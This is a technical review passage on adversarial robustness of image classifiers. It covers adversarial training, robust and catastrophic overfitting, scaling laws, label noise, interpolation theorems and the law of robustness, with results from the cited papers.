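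The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but in practice the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

Robust training needs a larger network than ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn to classify clean images well with ordinary training. A wide ResNet trained against PGD did better on CIFAR-10, reaching 87.3 percent accuracy on clean images and 45.8 percent under PGD at 8/255. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2 percent on clean images.

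Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that an adversarially trained network correctly classified essentially all of its training images under attack but 47 percent of attacked test images, a generalization gap of about 50 percentage points. On clean images the gap was about 13 points. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90 percent and close to the training figure, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the dataset.

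### Why robustness can take more data

Schmidt and colleagues explained the gap with a simple model of the data. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers, and each label $y$ is 1 or −1. The average image is $\theta^*$ for one class and $-\theta^*$ for the other. Each image is its class average plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each number. The length of $\theta^*$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

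A learner can estimate $\theta^*$ by multiplying each of $n$ training images by its label and averaging the results. The estimate $w$ then serves as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the true value plus an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On a clean image these errors mostly cancel, and the correct class leads by about $d$. An attacker who knows the weights can push every pixel against its weight, errors included, so that nothing cancels. This lowers the lead by

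$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| \approx 0.8\,\epsilon\, d\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

when the errors are larger than the true values. To keep the attacker's effect below $d$, the learner needs $n$ to be more than about $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. One training image is enough for good clean accuracy as long as $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. At that noise level $\sigma^2$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$, and so does the number of images needed for robustness.

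The table gives accuracies, in percent, for averages whose entries are all 1 or −1 and an attacker who can change each number by 0.25. The two sizes are those of a CIFAR-10 image and a typical ImageNet input, and the noise rises with $d^{1/4}$.

| Numbers per image | Noise $\sigma$ | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 5 | 1 | 98.5 | 49 |
| 3,072 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 99 |
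| 150,528 | 13.2 | 1 | 98.6 | 0 |
| 150,528 | 13.2 | 5 | 100 | 17 |
| 150,528 | 13.2 | 35 | 100 | 100 |

The larger image has 49 times as many numbers, so it takes seven times as many training images to bring the errors in the weights down to the same size.

A better learning method can't avoid this. Schmidt and colleagues proved that $n$ must exceed a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ for any method to do much better than guessing under attack. Their argument is that the training images give only a rough estimate of $\theta^*$. If every entry of that estimate is smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from one class and add it to the other. The two classes then look identical given what the learner knows. The same perturbation works against every learning method, which is another possible reason that adversarial examples transfer between models.

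The result depends on the data being Gaussian. In the paper's other model, every pixel is 1 or −1, with some pixels flipped at random. Rounding each pixel to the nearer value removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single training image is again enough. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

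Experiments on real images agree with the general prediction. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

Overfitting means that a looser fit to the training data would have done better on test data, so it is not quite the same as a shortage of data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that overfitting occurs in adversarial training. They trained a wide ResNet with 28 layers on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test error, the share of attacked test images that the network misclassifies, reached its minimum of 43.2 percent shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4 percent while the loss on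 attacked training images kept falling.

They found the same pattern on four datasets. The table gives robust test error in percent. The l-infinity limit was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others, and the final figures are averages over the last five passes.

| Dataset | l-infinity, best | l-infinity, final | l2, best | l2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
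| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The ImageNet figures come from published robust networks that Rice and colleagues trained for longer. Using the test set to pick the best point in training could exaggerate the harm from overfitting, so they also tried picking it with 1,000 held-out training images. On a smaller network, a ResNet18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the lowest at any point in training.

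Much of the apparent progress in adversarial training came from early stopping. TRADES, a popular variant that balances clean and robust error, had a published robust error of 43.4 percent. Plain adversarial training with well-timed early stopping reached 42.3 percent with the same network design and attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose to 50.6 percent.

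Rice and colleagues tried other remedies for overfitting on the ResNet18, but these worked less well than early stopping, which gave a robust test error of 46.9 percent. Cutout hides a random patch of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table shows the robust test error in percent for each remedy at its best setting.

| Remedy | Best during training | Final |
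|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Weight decay | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| 500,000 extra images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

Settings strong enough to stop the late rise in error also kept the network from fitting the data well. Only the extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it. The final figure for training with these images is poor mainly because the error fluctuated from one pass to the next.

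Making the network smaller did not prevent overfitting either. Rice and colleagues varied the width of their ResNets and found that robust error followed a double descent curve, with the widest networks doing best. At every width, however, training to the end gave a worse result than stopping early. Network size and training length therefore have separate effects on robust error, although increasing either one helps the network fit the data.

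### When robust overfitting is harmless in theory

Robust overfitting is not inevitable. Chen, Cao and Gu (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible error, with or without an attack. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer. They assume the data form two clusters with a small share of wrong labels. Training drives the loss on attacked training points, including mislabeled ones, to zero, while robust test error approaches the share of wrong labels if the perturbations are small enough.

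Both proofs require the number of dimensions $d$ to be at least a constant times $n^2\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has only 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, so $n^2$ is 2.5 billion. The theorems are therefore compatible with the harm that Rice and colleagues measured. Their condition is closer to the data in fields such as genetics, where a study may measure thousands of variables in a few dozen patients.

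### Catastrophic overfitting

Running ten steps of PGD on every image makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Training with the fast gradient sign method takes much less, but it can fail suddenly. In an experiment in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), a ResNet18 became steadily more robust on CIFAR-10 until around the 23rd pass through the data. Its accuracy under PGD then fell from 40.1 to 0 percent, while its accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent.

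This collapse is known as catastrophic overfitting, but it's an odd kind of overfitting, because both accuracies come from test images. The network had learned to withstand only one weak attack, and that ability carried over to new images.

The single-step attack follows the gradient at the clean image, so it finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays the same throughout the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how consistent the gradient is using gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient the attack followed was, on average, nearly perpendicular to the gradients at nearby points.

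They then reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

A one-dimensional example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) with a constant of −0.05 followed by a ReLU, shows how such a filter can mislead a single-step attack. On three clean pixels of brightness 0.5, the filter gives 0, the constant lowers this to −0.05, and the ReLU outputs zero. The gradient through the unit is also zero, so the attack gets no information from it. But if each pixel changes by 0.03, to 0.47, 0.53 and 0.47, the filter gives 0.12, four times the change in each pixel, and the unit outputs 0.07.

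Amplification is thus part of the mechanism, but it happened within one layer, so catastrophic overfitting does not require depth. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters that caused it in deep networks.

Wong and colleagues proposed starting the single step from a random point near the image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the largest perturbation limit at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start helps mainly because it makes the perturbation shorter on average. At a limit of 8/255 with early stopping, a step of 7/255 without a random start gave 45.35 percent robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60 percent with one. A full step of 8/255 gave 36.35 percent.

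GradAlign, the proposed remedy, penalizes low gradient alignment. It made training about three times slower than the plain single-step method but prevented the collapse even over 200 passes through the training data. Robust test accuracy still declined slightly after 30 passes, so robust overfitting seems to be a separate problem from the collapse.

The collapse remains a risk at large perturbation limits. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared training methods on CIFAR-100 using AutoAttack. At a limit of 8/255, N-FGSM, a newer single-step method, had a robust accuracy of 22.68 percent, close to the 23.78 percent for ten-step PGD. At 32/255, N-FGSM had a robust accuracy of 0 percent and PGD 4.13 percent.

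### What more data and computing power can do

If adversarial training suffers from a shortage of images, generated ones might help. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far this can go. They trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images and fitted the formula

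$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and dataset. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. With good images, the most efficient plan is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

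By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69 percent, was too large for its training set. With the same computing budget, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, trained with 300 million generated images, reached 73.71 percent under AutoAttack and 93.68 percent on clean images. Another network reached 71.7 percent without training on any real images.

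In the training runs used to fit the formula, each network saw nearly every image only once, so it had little chance to memorize them. The formula still predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The largest training run used a little more than $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of hundreds of millions and could easily be wrong.

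Part of the remaining error seems to come from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Average human accuracy was 90.46 percent, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. The team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because the attack had left no clear object in them or had turned the object into something else. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 percent. Three people are a very small sample, but the result suggests that 100 percent is the wrong target at a perturbation size of 8/255.

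### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' network still has the best-supported result on CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it as first on the leaderboard. Bunzel gives 75.28 percent for the most robust CIFAR-10 network, but that figure belongs to a version modified with MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal activations. RobustBench now ranks the modified version second, because an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10 percent. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench figure for a MeanSparse network likewise fell from 44.78 to 42.25 percent, below the leading network's 42.66 percent.

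On ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's survey is 62.12 percent at 4/255, for a vision transformer with MeanSparse. A drop like those on the smaller datasets would bring it to about 60 percent, close to the 60.1 percent that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network with 78.8 percent clean accuracy.

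All these networks lose some clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. Under l-infinity limits, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

### Why ordinary networks are a different case

Overfitting limits adversarial training, but it accounts for little of the difference between robust and ordinary networks. Rice and colleagues' wide ResNet classified 56.8 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at its best and 48.6 percent after overfitting. In Salvatore and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary network of the same design, trained without attacked images, gets 0 percent at the same perturbation limit. They used a stronger attack, but that can't explain a difference of almost 50 points.

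Schmidt and colleagues suggested that networks in general lack robustness because they fail to generalize from limited data. This explanation fits adversarially trained networks, which are robust on their training images but much less robust on new ones. Ordinary networks, however, have little robustness even on their training images. In the 2013 experiments, small perturbations made networks misclassify every digit in their training set.

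The Gaussian model resembles adversarial training in that its classifier is robust on training images but not on new ones. In the example with 3,072 numbers, the classifier built from one image leads by about 26 times $d$ on that image, and the attacker can lower the lead by only about $d$. On new images under attack, the same classifier is no better than guessing. The model does not describe ordinary networks, which are vulnerable on both training images and new ones.

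Robust overfitting also begins only after a network has learned to resist attacks, which is not a goal of ordinary training. Whether overfitting makes ordinarily trained networks more vulnerable is a separate question.

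## Noisy labels and exact fitting as causes of vulnerability, from 2020

The strongest argument that overfitting makes ordinary networks vulnerable concerns wrong labels. A network that fits its training set exactly must give the wrong answer on every mislabelled training image, and an attacker may be able to alter other images so that the network makes the same errors. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues found in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (2021, first released in 2020) that adding wrong labels can sharply reduce robust accuracy while clean accuracy falls much less. But networks trained on correct labels are also vulnerable, so the question is how much wrong labels add to the vulnerability.

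### Training with added label noise

In a simple test, Sanyal and colleagues took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST and made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to their pixels. They flipped some of the labels, trained a fully connected network, and attacked it with PGD at an l-infinity limit of 64/255.

The outcome depended on whether the network could memorize the flipped labels. When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the images in each class were so alike that the network could not distinguish the mislabelled ones, and its test error stayed low with or without an attack. With a variance of 0.5, it fitted every label, and test error rose, especially under attack. The result was clearest at a variance of 0.3, where the network's clean test error stayed very low but its error under attack rose rapidly as it began to memorize wrong labels.

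Sanyal and colleagues also compared the network's activations for different images. Most 0s that the attack made the network classify as 1s had activations close to those of training 0s mislabelled as 1s. Early in training, when the network already separated the two digits but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, it had far fewer adversarial examples than at the end.

They then gave random labels to a share of the training images in the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Error under attack jumped as the share of random labels grew, while clean error rose much more slowly. This held for a small convolutional network on MNIST and for ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10.

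### Wrong labels already in MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues also identified some mislabelled images in the original training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary training fitted these wrong labels, but adversarial training and its variant TRADES fitted none of them.

The results of a controlled experiment are more mixed, because adversarial training discouraged memorization but did not prevent it. With random labels on 15 percent of MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training digits, 994 of them mislabelled. Of the 9,000 digits given random labels, out of 60,000, about a tenth would get the right label by chance. That leaves about 8,100 wrong labels, and the adversarially trained network seems to have fitted roughly seven out of eight of them.

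Adversarial training also discouraged the network from learning unusual images with correct labels. Some test images closely resemble a single unusual training image. Ordinary networks classified both images correctly, while adversarially trained networks got both wrong, which helps to explain why robust networks lose accuracy on unperturbed images.

Sanyal and colleagues concluded that removing wrong labels would not be enough to make networks robust, and that the way a network represents its inputs also matters. They constructed a problem on a number line to show this. One type of classifier could not fit the wrong labels, and it made no test errors even under attack. Another type could fit every label and made no errors on clean test data, but its error rate under attack was at least 10 percent. They proved a similar result for a problem with no wrong labels.

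### A guarantee for every exact fit

Suppose that 50,000 training images fall into 100 equally likely regions, and that 1 percent of the labels are wrong. Each region is small enough for an attacker to move any image in it to any other point in it, and all its images belong to one class. A region then has about 500 training images, five of them mislabelled on average. The chance that it has none is

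$$\left(1 - \frac{0.01}{100}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.007 .$$

About 99.3 percent of regions therefore contain a mislabelled image. A network that fits the training set exactly must misclassify that image, so an attacker can reach an error from every image in the region. Accuracy on unperturbed images can still be almost perfect, because the errors may occur only at single points.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem that does not need equally likely regions or a single class in each. It has three main assumptions:

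- The training images are independent samples from the same distribution as the test images.
- Every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong.
- The classifier fits every training label, wrong ones included.

Choose any bounded part $C$ of the image space, and let $\mu(C)$ be the share of images that fall in it. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover $C$, where $\rho$ is the attacker's limit. Two points in the same ball are never more than $\rho$ apart. If the number of training images $m$ satisfies

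$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, an attacker can cause an error on at least a share $\mu(C)/4$ of all images. This holds for any classifier, however it was designed or trained.

The theorem is weaker than the simple count because it applies to less convenient data. It requires about 660,000 training images to guarantee, with 95 percent certainty, errors on only a quarter of test images when 100 balls cover all the images and 1 percent of the labels are wrong.

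### Why the count fails for photographs

Real image spaces have far too many regions for this argument to apply. Under the l-infinity norm, each region is a cube with sides of length $\rho$, so covering every image takes about $(1/\rho)^d$ cubes for $d$ pixel values. For MNIST with a limit of $\rho = 0.2$, that is $5^{784}$, or about $10^{548}$. Paleka and Sanyal give a rougher estimate of more than $10^{784}$. For CIFAR-10 with $\rho = 8/255$, the number exceeds $10^{4{,}600}$. If 1 percent of 50,000 labels are wrong, the 500 mislabelled images can occupy at most 500 of these cubes.

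Photographs fill only a tiny part of this space, but probably not a small enough part. Paleka and Sanyal compared two results for DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10. Error under attack reached 80 percent at a limit of 0.004 with 10 percent label noise, and at a limit of 0.001 with 70 percent. If the number of regions alone explained this trade-off, the images would have to vary in $k$ dimensions, where

$$\left(\frac{0.004}{0.001}\right)^k \approx \frac{0.7}{0.1},$$

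which makes $k$ about 1.4. Photographs obviously vary in more ways than that.

A better proof would not remove the problem. Paleka and Sanyal showed that for points spread evenly over a sphere in a high dimension $d$, some classifier can fit $1.01^d$ noisy labels exactly, or about 19 trillion when $d$ is 3,072, and still be robust to almost every attack. The training points are so far apart that the classifier can keep each error within a tiny region that attacks on almost no other points can reach.

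### How a network can spread its errors

Networks trained on noisy labels are much more vulnerable than the theorem requires. Paleka and Sanyal argue that inductive bias makes the networks' errors easier to reach. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training method to prefer some ways of fitting the data over others.

They illustrate the idea with data on a horizontal line in a plane. To fit a mislabelled point, one kind of classifier adds a T-shaped region of errors. The stem touches the line only at that point, but the head extends sideways just above the line. The classifier still labels new points on the line correctly, but a small upward push moves many of them into the head of a T. If the heads are wide, a few mislabelled points are enough to make most of the line vulnerable. Another classifier could fit the same labels by changing its answer only in a tiny interval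 around each mislabelled point, and would remain robust.

Nakkiran's black and white images may be an example of this, because the changes that fooled the network were probably too small to reach a mislabelled training image. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but do not prove, that label noise makes networks with one hidden layer vulnerable once the number of training examples reaches some polynomial, rather than an exponential, in the number of units and input dimensions.

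### Human mistakes do less harm than random ones

The experiments with added noise spread wrong labels evenly over the dataset, but people make more mistakes on some images than on others. Paleka and Sanyal compared these two kinds of label noise using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each image's label was decided by a majority vote of three people. About 9 percent of these labels were wrong for CIFAR-10 and 40 percent for CIFAR-100.

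They trained ResNet34 networks until the networks fitted these labels exactly, and trained others on the original labels or on labels with random errors at the same rate. On both datasets, random errors reduced robustness more than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorized the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorization scores than average, so they probably had few similar images. An error in a sparse region of image space puts few other images at risk. Random errors also fall among typical images, where they do more damage. Paleka and Sanyal proved that random errors are nearly as harmful as errors placed by an attacker, if the training set is somewhat larger and the perturbation limit is doubled in the random case.

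### Why an accurate linear model can be fragile

In benign overfitting, a linear model fits noisy labels by making tiny adjustments along many weak directions. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that these adjustments make the model vulnerable to adversarial attack.

They studied the weights $\hat\theta$ with the smallest l2 norm among all those that fit the data. An attacker who can move an input by a distance $\alpha$ can change the prediction by $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$. Fragility therefore depends on the length of the weights, and up to a constant factor,

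$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta\|^2 \ge \frac{n\,\sigma^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, and the sum is the total variance in the weak directions. Benign overfitting requires that total to be small compared with $n$. The same condition makes the right-hand side large. As $n$ grows, the model's error on clean inputs goes to zero, but its error under attack grows without limit.

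The earlier example had 100 training examples, five directions with variance 1 and 10,000 with variance 0.001. If the label noise has variance 1, fitting it produces weights with a squared length of about 100/10 = 10, because the weak directions have a total variance of 10. On a clean input, the noise shifts the prediction by only about 0.24. An attacker who changes the input by a tenth of its typical length can shift the prediction by about 1.2, while a random change of that length would typically shift it by about 0.01.

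Without label noise, the minimum-norm weights never have a larger norm than the true weights, so exact fitting alone does not make this model vulnerable. Hao and Zhang add that the robust linear classifiers of Chen and colleagues, which fit noisy labels, depend on the noise being low.

A penalty on large weights does not fully solve the problem. Hao and Zhang proved that, under further conditions on the data, any penalty strong enough to limit the error under attack makes the error on clean inputs many times larger than it would be without a penalty. But the clean error without a penalty is shrinking to zero, so the penalized model's clean error could also shrink to zero, only more slowly.

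They extended the main result to networks with one hidden layer so wide that training barely changes their weights. The proof requires far more input dimensions than training examples, and far more hidden units than the square of the input dimension. CIFAR-10 fails the first condition because it has only 3,072 input dimensions and many more training images, and the second condition would require far more than nine million hidden units. The theorem therefore does not cover an ordinary convolutional network, which also has many layers and learns new features during training.

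### Exact fitting by any method

Hao and Zhang's result concerns particular solutions, so another way of fitting the same data might be safer. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved limits on the adversarial robustness of every method that fits noisy data exactly or almost exactly. They studied regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

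Peng and Yang simulated the effect on a simple curve with 80 noisy data points and inputs between −2 and 2. They used local polynomial regression, which smooths over the noise. They also adjusted its predictions, only at the data points, to fall within a fixed distance of the noisy values. The table gives the median squared error with and without an attack that can shift each input by 0.05.

| Method | Fit to the noisy data | No attack | Attack |
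|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smoothed | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, adjusted | Within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Local polynomial, adjusted | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with singular weights | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm network, one hidden layer | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The adjusted versions isolate the effect of close fitting. Forcing the predictions to within 0.3 of the data did not change the error on clean inputs, but it tripled the error under attack. The network's results are less reliable because they varied widely between runs.

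More training data can make a network more vulnerable, an effect Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. With more training points, the attacker has more noisy values within reach and can pick the worst. Peng and Yang conclude that no change of network design can make a network optimally robust if it fits noisy data this closely.

That conclusion is hard to apply to photographs, for the same reason that the count of regions is. If training images were spread evenly over all possible images, the expected number within an l-infinity distance $r$ of a new image would be at most $n(2r)^d$. For 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values, this bound reaches 1 only when $r$ is about 0.5, half the brightness range. With $r$ = 8/255, it would reach 1 only if the images filled a space of about four dimensions. Peng and Yang note that higher dimensions can reduce the harm because the data points are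 further apart.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model fitting noisy data must be very sensitive to its input unless it has many more parameters than the fit requires. This is close to the opposite of the idea that networks are fragile because they have too many parameters.

Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $p$ the number of parameters. If the model's mean squared training error is below the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by at least $\epsilon$, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies

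$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes that:

- The labels contain some noise.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and small changes to them have a limited effect on the model's output.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens on a high-dimensional sphere.

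The proof compares the probability that a single smooth function fits the data with the number of functions the model can represent. Suppose the labels are random, either 1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't take both values often, so the chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. At least one of these is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

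For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring the hidden factors, a model with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. For the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained, with 1.65 million parameters, the lower bound is about 10, and it falls to 1 only at about 154 million parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke tentatively compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST. Assuming the digits vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, they predicted that a robust network would need between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at around 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. They acknowledge that both predictions depend on a guess at the true dimension of the data.

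### Large networks can be smooth but need not be

The law makes size necessary but not sufficient for a smooth exact fit, so it doesn't conflict with Hao and Zhang's results. A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so $p = d$ and the law requires a sensitivity that grows with $\sqrt{n}$. Their wide networks have far more than $nd$ parameters, so the law would allow a smooth fit, but training still produces a fragile one.

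Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, considered more general input distributions. According to Peng and Yang, Das and colleagues extended the law to other loss functions in 2025. Bubeck and Sellke had left open whether networks with one hidden layer could escape the law by using very large weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up that case.

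The Lipschitz constant suits classification poorly because it depends on the scale of the logits. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced it with the average distance from an image to the decision boundary. They proved that a classifier that fits noisy labels with about $n$ parameters must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance requires about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy. Many images can still be close to the boundary when the average distance is large, so this does not show that wide networks withstand attacks at the usual perturbation limits.

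### How much vulnerability wrong labels explain

Wrong labels matter most for very small perturbations. With 10 percent label noise, DenseNet121 reached 80 percent error at a perturbation limit of 0.004, which is about one brightness step. At the usual limit of eight steps, an ordinary network trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels already misclassifies nearly every image, so label noise can add almost no further error.

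The original labels probably contain too few mistakes to explain that failure. Memorizing human errors in 9 percent of the labels made a CIFAR-10 network only slightly less robust, and the original dataset presumably has far fewer errors. Vulnerability also doesn't require memorized errors, since the linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested in 2013 were vulnerable without fitting their training sets exactly.

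Wrong labels could explain much more of a network's vulnerability if its training dataset has many random errors or an attacker has tampered with it. Sanyal and colleagues warn that someone could insert wrong labels to make a network easier to attack without lowering its test accuracy, so ordinary testing would not reveal the damage.

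## Whether depth and convolution are themselves to blame, from 2019

Theorems and experiments since 2019 give little support to the idea that depth or convolution makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. Network design might be a cause because a tiny change to the input can reverse the output of even an untrained network, which has memorized no labels. But the change needed to reverse a random network's output is about the same size whether the network has several layers or one, and networks without convolution are no more robust at the usual perturbation limits when trained equally.

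### Larger images mean larger gradients

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018, final version 2019), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues calculated how the sensitivity of networks before training depends on the number of pixel values, $d$. They measured sensitivity by the sum of the absolute derivatives of an output with respect to the pixels, because the best attack under a small l-infinity limit ε changes the output by about ε times this sum.

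Training starts from random weights, scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much as they pass through the network. For a single unit connected to all $d$ pixel values, the weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so their absolute values add up to about $0.8\sqrt{d}$. If the pixel values have a typical size of 0.5, so does the unit's output. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can move that output by about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and by about 9.7 for an ImageNet input, which has 150,528. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, the size of the weights stayed fixed as $d$ grew, so the attacker's effect grew with $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$.

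The same law holds for deep networks. Under the usual rule for networks with ReLUs, called He initialization, a unit with $n$ inputs gets random weights with variance $2/n$. Backpropagation carries derivatives from each unit to its $n$ inputs. About half the ReLUs are off, so the sum of the squared derivatives is multiplied on average by

$$n \times \frac{2}{n} \times \frac{1}{2} = 1 .$$

The l2 norm of the gradient therefore stays about the same regardless of the number of layers. Because this norm is spread over $d$ pixels, each derivative typically has a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the sum of the absolute derivatives is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. This holds for both fully connected and convolutional layers. The theorem does not cover residual connections, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller.

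### What changes with training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the law holds after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side, copying pixels to fill the space. They trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute derivatives still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with it. Adversarial training weakened the effect and, when strong enough, removed it.

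Tanay and Griffin had found that enlarging MNIST digits made a linear SVM no easier to attack. The starting weights probably explain the difference. When a linear classifier trains on copied pixels, the weights on all copies of a pixel receive the same update, so their random initial differences persist unless something like weight decay shrinks them. These differences have no effect on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them. Training an SVM finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which removes these differences.

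The experiments also give some evidence of overfitting. As training continued, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and this gap widened with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may return to their initial gradient properties away from the training images. Further training after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy but made the networks much more vulnerable, so early stopping worked as a defence.

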